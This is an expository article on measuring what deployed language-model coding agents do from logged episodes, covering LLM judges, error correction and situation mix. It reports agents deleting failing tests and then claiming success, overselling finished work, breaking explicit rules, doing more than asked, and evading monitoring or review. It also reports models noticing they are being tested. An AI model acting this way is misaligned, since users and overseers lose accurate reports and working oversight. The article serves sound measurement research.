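# Measuring what deployed language-model agents do from logged episodes

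## What an agent log records and what people ask of it

A language-model agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that calls tools, such as a shell or a web browser, in a loop to carry out a task. The software around it usually stores the instruction it received, the text it wrote, and each tool call and result in a record that researchers call a log or a transcript. AI companies, government institutes and academics read logs to learn how agents behave in real use, since tests before release cannot cover everything that happens afterwards. Much of the evidence so far concerns programming. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that customers' agents make through the company's public programming interface.

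### Agents, scaffolds and episodes

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's definition covers any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also requires the system to run in a loop and decide for itself how to complete the task. A chatbot may use tools too, but mainly to answer the current request.

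A language model only produces text. The software that runs its commands and returns the results is called the scaffold, and it also supplies the model's tools, prompts and memory. The scaffold affects how well an agent performs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which adding a missing tool often raised performance by more than 10%. A figure taken from logs therefore describes a model inside a particular scaffold, and it may not hold for the same model in a different one.

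An episode is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the point where the agent stops. Datasets use other words for this unit, and use them inconsistently. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) counts 635,886 "sessions" on 363,624 "tasks" in public logs collected from the code-hosting site GitHub. A developer who asks for a second round of changes starts a new session on the same task, so a session there is close to an episode. In most other collections, a session is a whole conversation, which may hold dozens of requests. Anyone comparing counts across datasets first has to check how each one defines a session.

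### The parts of a log

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. They had benchmark tests in mind, but the division also fits everyday use, with one exception in the outputs.

The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts. They include the task and its constraints, the list of tools, the conditions under which the loop stops, and any standing instructions from the company that provides the model. They also include the requested goal, which is what the user or operator asked the agent to do in that episode. These inputs come from several parties, and it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. In AgentLogs, for example, the session record often lacks the project's file of custom instructions or the comment thread that set the agent to work. Some of that material appears later in the log, as a prompt or inside a tool call, but Richards and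 colleagues warn that it may be difficult to extract reliably. If an agent deletes a test, a line in a missing instruction file could determine whether it overstepped or followed instructions.

The execution is a loop in which the model writes some text, often starting with reasoning, and calls a tool. The scaffold runs the call and returns the result, which the model reads before its next step. Loops range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. Sessions in AgentLogs with a non-empty log average 45.6 tool calls; about 40% of all calls view, search or edit files, and another 37% run shell commands. The returned results deserve as much attention as the calls because they contain what the agent learned along the way. Dubois and colleagues mention a case from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents go along with harmful requests, in which a file path in the error messages revealed to the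 model that it was being evaluated. Researchers noticed this only later.

The outputs are the final submission and, on a benchmark, the grade. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, criteria and decision as well, since graders make mistakes. In everyday use, usually nobody grades the work, which leaves the state of the files, the agent's closing message and whatever the user writes next. An achieved outcome is a description that is true of the state the episode ended in, whether or not anyone asked for that outcome. Many such descriptions are true of a single end state, such as "the test passes", "the project has one more file" and "the date function now accepts two-digit years".

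The end product leaves out most of this. On GitHub, an agent delivers its work as a pull request, which is a proposed code change with a description. A reader can't tell from the pull request alone which files the agent opened, whether it ran the tests, or how it responded when they failed. The same correct patch might come from working out the bug or, in an example from Kirgis and colleagues, from copying a fix out of the project's version history.

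### Four questions about the same record

Dubois and colleagues distinguish questions about an agent's behaviour ("Is it excessively verbose?"), its propensities ("Does it refuse harmful requests?") and its capabilities ("Can the agent solve complex tasks?"). People who read logs often also want to know what the agent was trying to do.

Three of these need definitions because people often confuse them in ordinary speech. A tendency, or propensity, is how likely the agent is to behave in a certain way in a given kind of situation without being asked to. A capability is how reliably the agent reaches a goal when it is asked to and has the proper equipment. Intent is the outcome the agent acted to bring about, as opposed to a side effect, an accident or a mistake.

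In an invented episode, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test for a function that adds up invoices. The agent runs the tests, finds the failure, edits the function and runs the tests again, but the same test fails. The agent then deletes the file containing that test, runs the remaining tests, which pass, and reports that all tests now pass.

A reader can easily establish what happened by reading the tool calls and their results. The closing message would mislead them, although every word of it is true. Such messages are a known source of error. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real programming sessions for breakdowns, which they defined as points where a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. In 22.58% of the 16,118 breakdowns they kept, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing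 success too early.

This episode alone can't show whether the agent tends to delete tests. Measuring that tendency requires many episodes in which the agent failed to repair a test, and a count of how many ended with the agent deleting it. It also requires the full instructions for each episode, to exclude deletions that somebody requested.

Inferring a capability from a set of episodes requires still more information, because one has to know that someone asked for the goal, that the tools were sufficient and that the agent made a proper attempt. The agent failed to repair the invoice function, but perhaps the scaffold gave it no access to a file it needed, or perhaps it gave up early on a task it could have done. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test of agents built on nine models, using 71 hacking exercises. One agent refused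 to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the model provider's filter for policy violations in 30%. A score that records only success or failure does not distinguish those attempts from failures of skill.

Intent is the hardest thing to establish from a log. An agent that deleted a failing test may have wanted a clean run, concluded that the test was out of date, or meant to replace the file with a better version and stopped halfway. All three explanations fit the same tool calls. The model's reasoning just before the deletion would help, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that intent often appears there before any action reflects it. A thousand more deletions would help very little, since each explanation predicts deletions. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know what the agent does when the situation changes, such as when deleting the file no longer makes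 the failure go away, but an ordinary log records only the one course of events that took place.

### Gaps in the record

The log also omits what people do outside the session. A developer who dislikes the agent's code may throw it away without comment or repair it by hand in an editor. Tang and colleagues could not count either response. They note that a developer is likely to complain when an agent breaks an explicit rule, but more likely to fix a small coding error quietly. Their figures therefore probably overstate how common rule-breaking is relative to plain bugs.

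A log may show a breakdown without showing its cause. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause from the log for 26.85% of their breakdowns, and for close to half of those involving faulty code. Missing context can also lead to false findings against agents. They used a judge, a language model that labels logs by written criteria, and when they checked 100 of its findings by hand, they saw that some faulted agents based on project files or tool calls that the log didn't contain.

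Some episodes are never logged. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a tool that saves each session alongside the code it led to. The tool publishes no log if a developer abandons the agent's work entirely. The logged sessions average 73.2 on a success scale from 0 to 100. The share of sessions missing for this reason is unknown, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that if it were 20% of all sessions, each scored zero, the true average would be 58.6. The logs also omit the time users spend reading and checking the agent's work.

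Missing reasoning differs from the other gaps because model providers create it deliberately. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the model's raw reasoning. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newest models omit even that by default. OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning and supplies summaries on request, according to its *Reasoning models*. SWE-chat has reasoning text for only about 6,600 of its sessions. The part of the log that bears most directly on intent is therefore often only a summary, and it is often missing.

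A provider sees some agents' work only in fragments. When a customer builds its own agent on Anthropic's models, each step reaches Anthropic as a separate request, and the company has no reliable way to join those requests into one session. For these agents, it studied 998,481 tool calls one at a time, each with its accompanying context. This method can show what kinds of action agents take, but not how those actions combine over a session. It also over-represents jobs that need many calls. Anthropic can't see whether a person later reviews the result or whether an action was real. A stock trade in the data might be a simulation, and the company believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. Anthropic can, however, follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own programming agent.

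### Who holds the logs

Providers hold by far the most log data. A later Anthropic study used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. According to Richards and colleagues, Microsoft researchers described 13.5 million conversations with coding agents but released only aggregate figures. Even Anthropic's own researchers could not read the underlying data for the autonomy study, for privacy reasons, so they relied on Claude to classify it.

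Organisations that use agents have their own logs, on a much smaller scale. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, studied 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in a single month. Evaluators also generate logs by running tests. The AI Security Institute's hacking exercises yielded 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel.

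Outsiders mostly rely on logs from developers who work in public. SWE-chat contains sessions that people chose to publish. AgentLogs collects the logs of GitHub's cloud agents, which GitHub displays on every public project without developers having to opt in. AgentLogs lacks sessions from private projects and developers' own machines, and nearly all its sessions come from one product, GitHub's Copilot agent. The model's name is missing from 25.3% of the sessions. Both collections lean towards open-source programmers, and about 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the project that makes the logging tool.

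There are fair reasons for keeping logs closed. They can contain private code, passwords and personal details, and Baumann and colleagues had to remove credentials and names before releasing theirs. Removing sensitive material can also remove most of what a researcher would want. TraceLab, another public collection, left out the prompts, the tool inputs and the agents' output. Kirgis and colleagues expect companies to also cite trade secrets and the risk of contamination, in which published test material ends up in the training data of later models. They propose redaction and controlled access for independent evaluators. Until such measures are common, outsiders can't check most claims about deployed agents against the logs behind them.

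### A thousand invented episodes

With an invented set of logs, we can fix the facts in advance and ask what follows from them. Suppose that developers ask a coding agent 1,000 times to fix a failing test. In every episode, the requested goal is to repair the fault in the code so that the test passes. The episodes end as follows.

| State at the end of the episode | Episodes | Requested goal reached |
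|---|---|---|
| The agent has fixed the fault, and the test passes | 700 | Yes |
| The agent has deleted the test | 60 | No |
| The test still fails, and the agent has left behind a working logging function | 90 | No |
| The test still fails, and there is no new logging function | 150 | No |

Nobody asked for a logging function, which writes notes about a running program to a file. The invoice episode is one of the 60 deletions.

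We assume the table is a complete record of what happened, but it doesn't answer the other questions. The agent deleted the test in 6% of episodes, but the table doesn't distinguish tests that were easy to repair from those that tempted the agent to look for a workaround. The agent succeeded in 70% of episodes, and in some of the other 30% it may have lacked a tool or a file. In 90 episodes, it wrote a logging function. An analyst could count those episodes as successes at writing a logging function, which is called outcome relabelling, and the function does work in every one of them. But programmers often add logging to track down a bug, so the agent may have failed to find the bug and left the logging code in place.

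## Labelling episodes and counting how often a behaviour occurs

In the invented example, we could state that the coding agent deleted the test in 60 of 1,000 episodes. With real logs, somebody has to find the episodes where the behaviour occurs, and few teams can read thousands of long logs in full. Analysts usually have a language-model judge read most of the logs, and they check a sample of its labels by hand. Judges make mistakes, and when a behaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases.

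Dubois and colleagues describe the work in seven steps. The analyst states a purpose, organises the logs, reads some of them, narrows the question to signs that could appear in a log, builds a scanner, validates it and uses the results. A scanner is any automated check of a log, from a search for an error message to a judge that applies written criteria, called a rubric. Inspect Scout, the free software they use, can run scanners over thousands of logs in parallel. It comes with ready-made scanners for refusals, calls to missing tools and signs that a model has recognised a test, according to the AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*.

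Dubois and colleagues tried the steps on a set of 40 hacking challenges, where agents had done worse than expected. They read some of the low-scoring logs and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. They then wrote a rubric for a judge, with four categories running from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal.

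### Choosing the unit

A rate needs a unit, which might be a tool call, a turn (one message in the exchange) or a whole session. If each of the 1,000 invented episodes contains 40 tool calls, the agent deleted the test in 6% of episodes and in 0.15% of tool calls. Among the 300 episodes where it failed to repair the fault, the rate was 20%. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one could form a quite different impression of the agent depending on which one it is.

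How much of a log to judge at once often depends on the behaviour. A single tool call is enough to show that a command timed out, but spotting a contradiction between an agent's plan and its later actions requires the whole log. Dubois and colleagues judged refusals on whole logs because a model may refuse at first and comply later.

The unit in which data is stored may be the wrong unit to count. In *Precise Records, Unstable Meanings*, Bosch (2026) audited twelve weeks of records from one coding-agent system. Of its 41,495 log files, 87 spanned more than eight hours, but 46 of those fell below eight hours when Bosch subtracted the longest gap in each file. The proportions may be unusual because they come from one deployment, but a file's span can overstate how long an agent worked wherever files stay open while nobody is working.

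### Defining the behaviour and writing a rubric

A label such as "deleted the test" needs a definition that settles borderline cases. An agent might mark the test as skipped, remove its only check but leave the file in place, or move the test to another folder. The developer might also have asked for the removal in an instruction file. One possible definition counts an episode only if the agent removed or disabled the failing test, nobody had asked for this, and no equivalent test exists at the end.

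A short program can compare the files before and after, and if that answers the question, no judge is needed. A judge is useful for questions that require reading, such as whether anyone had asked for the removal and whether a new test is equivalent.

The rubric contains the judge's instructions for applying the definition. Dubois and colleagues recommend describing every category in words, because models given only a numerical scale sometimes cluster their scores at particular values. They also suggest including examples that fit and examples that don't, adding facts missing from the log (such as the intended solution), and allowing an "other" category for unforeseen cases. The judge should give its reasoning and cite the relevant lines before its verdict, because judges sometimes report content that isn't in the log. Long logs may need splitting, since models tend to overlook things in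 the middle. The rubric should also state that the judge's task is to grade the log, because in the refusal study the judge sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead. Much of this advice comes from practitioners' experience, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge, and few controlled comparisons exist.

### Checking the judge against people

To validate a judge, people label a sample of episodes without seeing the judge's labels, and the analyst compares the two sets. The most important measures are sensitivity, the share of real cases that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of all other episodes that it leaves unflagged.

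Suppose the judge in the invented example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 54 of the 60 deletions, along with 47 (5%) of the other 940 episodes. Only 54 of its 101 flags are correct, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 53%.

One careful person can label matters of fact, but Dubois and colleagues recommend using several people for matters of judgement, because labellers will often disagree. They treated refusal as fairly objective and had one researcher label the validation set. The scanner chose the right category out of four for 99.0% of 400 samples. They then refined a definition after seeing the results and tested the scanner on the same set again, which probably overstates its accuracy somewhat. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, advise testing a revised rubric on logs that were not used in the revision.

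The choice of sample can also mislead. Dubois and colleagues remind analysts to check unflagged episodes as well as flagged ones. Suppose somebody reads all 101 flagged episodes and 100 of the 899 unflagged ones. The flagged episodes contain 54 deletions. The judge missed six more among the 899 unflagged episodes, so the sample of 100 will most likely contain one or none. The judge then appears to catch 54 out of 54 or 55 deletions, when it really catches 54 out of 60. To correct for this, the analyst has to count each unflagged episode in the sample about nine times, because it represents about nine.

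### Correcting the count

The raw count of 101 overstates the 60 deletions by two thirds. If we know the judge's error rates, we can undo this. The judge flags real cases at a rate equal to its sensitivity and all other episodes at a rate of one minus its specificity, so:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

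In this example, the corrected rate is (0.101 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.051 / 0.85, or 6%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

If the agent had deleted the test in only 1% of episodes, the same judge would catch 9 of the 10 deletions and wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990 episodes. Only about 15% of its flags would be correct. The flagged rate would be 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate, and the formula would still recover 1%. But the formula doesn't identify which flags are correct, so anyone who wants to quote an example or fix a particular episode still has to read it.

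Lee and colleagues also show that the raw figure is too high whenever the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is one third for this judge. Raw counts will therefore tend to overstate any rarer behaviour, unless the judge produces very few false positives.

Measuring how often a behaviour occurs requires human labels. In Bosch's audit, an automatic anomaly detector flagged 20,860 of 31,904 turns, about 65%. Nobody had independently labelled the turns, so the true failure rate could be well above or well below that, and Bosch declines to call the figure a failure rate.

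### Putting an interval on the rate

The corrected 6% carries uncertainty from the finite number of episodes and from the finite number of human labels behind the two error rates. Lee and colleagues combine them in one formula for the variance:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²

p is the flagged rate, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity, c the specificity and n the number of episodes the judge read. People have labelled m₀ episodes as lacking the behaviour and m₁ as having it.

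Suppose people labelled 200 other episodes without a deletion and 50 with one. The 95% interval runs from 2.0% to 10.0%, and a small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend moves it to 1.4% to 9.9%. An analyst who treated the judge's error rates as known would report 3.8% to 8.2%, which is far too narrow. About two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so further labelling should focus on episodes without a deletion. With 1,000 of those instead of 200, the interval narrows to 3.3% to 8.7%.

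The formula treats episodes as independent, but they often aren't. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, a session had a 0.519 chance of containing a breakdown if the previous session on the same project had one, and a 0.336 chance otherwise. A common remedy is to resample whole groups of episodes many times and recompute the estimate each time. For agent logs, a group would be all the episodes from one project or developer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this method to reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviewers of a paper were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 hand-labelled pairs. To get intervals for a set of 65,704 pairs, the researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times and redrew the error rates each time.

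A harder problem arises when analysts measure a judge's error rates on one agent and reuse them on another. For example, a second agent might delete tests in 4% of episodes and write long, apologetic messages that lead the judge to wrongly flag 8% of ordinary episodes instead of 5%. The judge would then flag 11.3% of episodes in total, which the old error rates would correct to 7.4%. The second agent would appear to delete tests more often than the original agent, whose rate is 6%, when it actually does so less often.

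Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real data. The test compared two models' answers to exam questions and applied the same judge error rates to both. On biology questions, one comparison gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately on each model before using shared rates, but this takes much of the labour that sharing was meant to save.

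### Breakdowns in 20,574 coding sessions

Tang and colleagues used judges at every stage of the largest public study of this kind of failure in real coding work. They drew 14,789 sessions from chat histories that developers exported with a tool called SpecStory, and 5,785 from SWE-chat. Developers worked in a code editor in 12,231 of all these sessions and at the command line in the rest.

The study calls a breakdown "misalignment" and counts one only when the developer visibly objects. In much writing on AI safety, misalignment means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, which this study does not attempt to measure. It counts an agent that misunderstands a vague request if the developer objects, and it misses a test deletion that the developer doesn't notice. If developers had objected to 25 of the 60 deletions in the invented example, this method could find at most those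 25.

GPT-5.4 read each whole session, because an objection in the eighth message may concern an instruction in the third. It recorded 29,896 candidate breakdowns, each with quotations as evidence. Checking 100 of them by hand revealed two kinds of false positive. In the first, which Tang and colleagues call "normative prior bias", GPT-5.4 had applied its own standard of good conduct, for instance by faulting the agent for not asking before it acted, although the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. The second, "observational blind spots", occurred where the correct label depended on files or tool calls missing from the log.

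They then ran GPT-5.4 again, this time only to check whether the quotations supported each claim. This pass kept 16,118 candidates, or 53.9%, so stopping after the first pass would have almost doubled the number of breakdowns reported. Blind spots accounted for 57.72% of the rejections and the judge's own standards for the other 42.28%. The original prompt had already required quotations and told the judge to prefer precision over completeness, so careful instructions alone did not prevent the errors.

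The second pass might also have thrown out real breakdowns. Tang and colleagues tested this by removing its descriptions of typical errors, which made it more lenient. They checked 30 of the records it now let through, and 27 were false.

Two annotators reviewed 200 of the surviving records and estimated the precision at 0.93, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.96, so roughly 1,100 of the 16,118 are probably wrong. It is less clear how many real breakdowns the judge missed. Annotators rated the judge's completeness on 30 sessions, using a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.77. That is encouraging, but the correction formula needs sensitivity, which this rating doesn't measure.

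A judge also sorted the breakdowns into types. Some have more than one type, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Type of breakdown | Example | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit rule | Keeps asking for confirmation after the developer said not to | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread the request | Builds infinite scrolling when asked for pagination | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
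| Misreported its own work | Declares ten out of ten tasks complete, and the feature fails on first use | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | Adds a test that expects the wrong year | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | Blames old settings for errors in the current code | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than asked | Reformats a presentation when asked why one slide is landscape | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
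| Issued a malformed command | Uses syntax that the developer's shell doesn't accept | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Broken rules make up half of the breakdowns at the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger jobs. This doesn't mean command-line agents are worse overall, because developers objected less often there (0.051 breakdowns per user message, against 0.132 in editors), and the two groups also differ in their agents and tasks. Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns per message fell, while broken rules and misreporting made up a growing share of them. We can't determine from these shares alone whether either problem became more common.

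The labels for type are reasonably good. On 100 records, the judge matched two researchers' agreed labels 84% of the time for type, but only 72% for cause and 64% for severity of damage. Working separately, the researchers had agreed with each other on 65% of causes and 71% of severities, so part of the difficulty comes from the questions themselves.

This matters for the study's most reassuring result, that 90.5% of breakdowns led only to wasted effort or lost trust for the developer. The judge classified 11 breakdowns, or 0.07%, as damage that is hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history or deleting unsaved work. A check of 100 records would probably contain no such case, so nobody knows how well the judge recognises them. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%, but that limit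 is nearly thirty times the original 0.07%.

Tang and colleagues count a breakdown only where a developer pushed back, so most mistakes that agents notice and repair themselves never enter the data. Only 9.33% of breakdowns have a visible resolution, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. They take this as a sign that safety depends on developers' oversight, but this result, too, follows largely from how they define a breakdown.

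### How analysts' choices sway the result

Careful analysts can publish different rates from the same logs. In the invented example, one could report that the judge flagged 10.1% of episodes, another that the agent deleted the test in 6%, and a third that it did so in 20% of the episodes where it couldn't fix the fault. Pilditch and colleagues list the judge model, the rubric, the unit and the statistics among the choices involved, and borrow the phrase "garden of forking paths" from statistics. Each choice may be defensible, but problems arise when an analyst tries several and keeps the one with the most striking result, perhaps without noticing.

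Transect, a software tool released in October 2026, builds on Inspect Scout. Analysts write down their categories once for a whole family of tests, and they should do so before analysing the runs they want to compare. The tool can put the same question to one judge several times, or to several models, and it links every label to the passage it is based on.

In one demonstration, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The same model, acting as judge, labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs by research activity five times. All five labels agreed for 474 outputs (81.7%). Only two outputs were labelled "Hypothesising". The agent might have had few ideas of its own, or the judge might have missed ideas formed in passing because each output could have only one label.

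Agreement of this kind shows that a judge is consistent, but not that its labels are right. If it mistakes every moved test for a deleted one, asking five times will produce the same error five times. Transect includes a further check that replaces the category names with neutral codes and keeps the definitions. If the labels then change by more than they do between ordinary repeats, the judge may be relying on a word like "cheating" instead of its definition. Pilditch and colleagues say that passing this check doesn't prove the labels right either, and that proving it requires a comparison with human labels.

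They also want analysts to keep the logs, the selection of runs, the categories, the judge's settings and the stored results, so others can re-examine the findings. The selection is especially important because Transect by default picks the earliest successful attempt at a task, which would be a poor basis for a study of failures.

Researchers now ask coding agents to analyse logs, which leaves some of these choices to the agents. *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), from the research organisation Transluce, warns that such agents may misread the data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that suit a story, without any of this showing in the finished answer. Transluce instead has the coding agent write a plan. A query step selects and groups logs with a database command, and a reading step sends the selected logs to a language model with a fixed prompt and answer format. A person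 can approve the plan on a web page before the model reads anything, and citations in the results link back to the logs.

In Transluce's demonstration, a model looks for cheating by scoring each of 200 successful attempts at a programming benchmark from 1 to 10 for suspiciousness. Somebody still has to decide which scores count as cheating. Because the query selects only successful attempts, any resulting rate would leave out agents that cheated and failed anyway. A reviewer can see this selection in the plan, but users can also tell the coding agent to approve its own plans, in which case a person may never check it.

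Neither tool prevents an analyst from trying ten rubrics and publishing only one. This would be much harder to hide if analysts published the rubric, the unit and the denominator before running the judge.

### Whether judges are too unreliable to use

In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of deployed agents that handle transactions found only about 20% of the known patterns of defect, and in one test it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is no evidence about the true rate. This holds for a kind of fault that the judge always misses, but it is too strong if we know the judge's sensitivity to the behaviour. At 20% sensitivity, for example, no flags in 1,000 episodes would put the true rate below about 1.5%. The sensitivity has to be for that specific behaviour, because an average over patterns can hide faults that the judge never catches.

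Correction can't make up for a judge this weak, because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and a small divisor magnifies errors in the flagged rate. The judge in the invented example has a divisor of 0.85, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate shifts the corrected rate by 1.2 points. With a divisor of 0.1, the same error shifts it by ten points. Fiedler found divisors from 0.09 to 0.67 for two judges grading exam answers, and suggests reporting the divisor with any published corrected rate.

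Other judges do well, but a model's accuracy can vary from one question to another. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, GPT-5.4 was good at recognising breakdowns but poor at rating the damage. A judge's accuracy therefore has to be checked against human labels separately for each behaviour, although people also disagree with one another on the hard questions.

A better argument against judges is that the human labels might be enough by themselves. In the invented example, the judge and 250 hand labels gave an interval from 2.0% to 10.0%. Hand-labelling 250 episodes drawn at random, with no judge, would have given a narrower interval, from about 3.1% to 8.9%. Lee and colleagues find that which method is better depends on the judge's error rates and the behaviour's true rate.

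The judge is more useful when its flags determine which episodes people read. Suppose people use the same 250 labels on all 101 flagged episodes and 149 of the unflagged ones, counting each deletion in the unflagged sample about six times to account for the unflagged episodes they didn't read. The estimated number of deletions would typically be off by five or six, even though nearly half of the judge's flags are wrong. With 250 randomly chosen episodes, it would typically be off by about 13.

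## When a frequency in the logs is a tendency of the agent

Suppose careful labelling has confirmed that the coding agent in the invented example deleted the test in 60 of its 1,000 episodes. That 6% rate depends partly on which tests developers gave the agent during that period. With different tests, the rate can double even if the agent's tendency in each kind of situation stays the same. To infer the tendency from the rate, an analyst has to know which situations the agent met and how often.

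### The mix of situations

Suppose 200 of the episodes involved an ambiguous test, which might be out of date or might point to a real fault, and the other 800 involved a clear one. The agent deleted 50 of the ambiguous tests (25%) and 10 of the clear ones (1.25%). The logged rate is a sum over the kinds of situation, where each term is how common that kind is times how often the agent misbehaves in it:

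logged rate = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

Each w is the share of episodes of one kind, and each p is the rate of the behaviour within that kind. Here the logged rate is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.0125 = 0.05 + 0.01, or 6%.

The p values estimate the agent's tendencies, while the w values describe its workload. If the same agent moved to a project where half the tests are ambiguous, it would delete about 13% of all tests (0.50 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.0125). Someone who watched only the overall deletion rate might think an update had made the agent worse.

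Comparing logged rates can also rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose a second agent deletes 20% of ambiguous tests and 1% of clear ones, so it behaves better than the original agent in both situations. If 60% of the tests that developers give it are ambiguous, its logged rate is 12.4%, about twice the original agent's 6%. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The usual remedy is to apply each agent's rates for ambiguous and clear tests to the same mix of tests. With the original agent's workload, the second agent would delete 4.8% of tests.

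In practice, a single model's rate varies over time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared weekly rates of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more between weeks with the same model than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed the standing instructions and other settings during those weeks, so a shifting mix of requests may explain only part of the variation.

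Dividing the logs by situation makes the estimates less precise. Even with perfect labels and independent episodes, the 95% interval runs from 19.5% to 31.4% for ambiguous tests and from 0.7% to 2.3% for clear tests. Finer divisions leave fewer episodes in each group. If a kind of situation never came up, the logs provide no estimate for it.

The kinds must also describe what the agent faced, independently of what it did next. An annotator who reads a log to the end may call a test ambiguous partly because the agent deleted it, which inflates the 25%. Showing annotators only the part of the log before the deletion avoids this.

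Situations that the agent helps to bring about pose a subtler problem. The agent deleted the test in 20% of the 300 episodes where it failed to repair the fault. A more skilled agent might fail in only 100 episodes and delete the test in 30 of them. Its overall rate would be 3%, half the original agent's, but its rate after a failed repair would be 30%. A developer choosing between the two agents probably cares more about the overall rate, whereas a researcher studying how agents respond to failure needs the rate after a failed repair. Even those rates aren't quite comparable, because the faults that a more skilled agent fails to repair are probably harder.

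### Two behaviours in 8,600 coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) measured two behaviours in about 8,600 real sessions, some from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's use of coding agents. "Overselling success" means making misleading, false or overconfident statements about the work, such as calling an unfinished task done. "Monitor evasion" means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission.

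One of the oversold sessions resembles the invented invoice episode. A developer had asked the agent to update a set of tests. The agent failed to convert one of them and deleted it. It noted the deletion in its reasoning, but then reported that it had converted the tests.

A judge read each session and recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether that was a close call, and whether the case was severe. Severe cases were flagrant or consequential. Flagrant meant blatant and persistent, or with evidence of malicious intent. Consequential meant the agent's actions had serious results, such as hard-to-reverse damage or unreviewed code going straight into a live product. Claude Fable drafted the rubrics from descriptions and annotated examples, and people revised them, taking particular care to avoid false alarms in the severe category.

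| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The SWE-chat figures correspond to roughly 95 and 86 sessions. In Transluce's sessions, the judge found at most one severe case of monitor evasion and only a few of overselling. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide, but a difference in the agents' tendencies is only one of the remaining explanations.

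The definitions leave room for other explanations. An agent can evade review only where review exists, and a developer who lets it merge its own changes has given it permission. An agent with no access to the live product can't push unreviewed code there, even if it is inclined to. The severe rate therefore depends partly on how much access developers grant. The tasks and models may also differ between the two collections, and people who study agents' failures professionally may supervise their own agents more closely than most.

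Comparisons between models have the same problem. Zhang warns that they are unreliable because each model worked on a different, non-random subset of the sessions. For example, if developers save their hardest tasks for the strongest model, that model will more often face tasks it can't complete honestly. Analysts could adjust for task difficulty if the logs recorded it, but logs seldom do. A company could avoid the problem by assigning incoming tasks to models at random, so that each model gets the same mix on average.

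The 2% figures can be used without adjustment to estimate how many incidents to expect. If future use resembles SWE-chat, 100,000 sessions would contain roughly 1,900 severe cases of monitor evasion, whatever the causes.

### Tests that the model recognises

A test also equalises the mix of situations, because it puts every agent through the same artificial ones. But a model may recognise the test and act differently than it would in real work.

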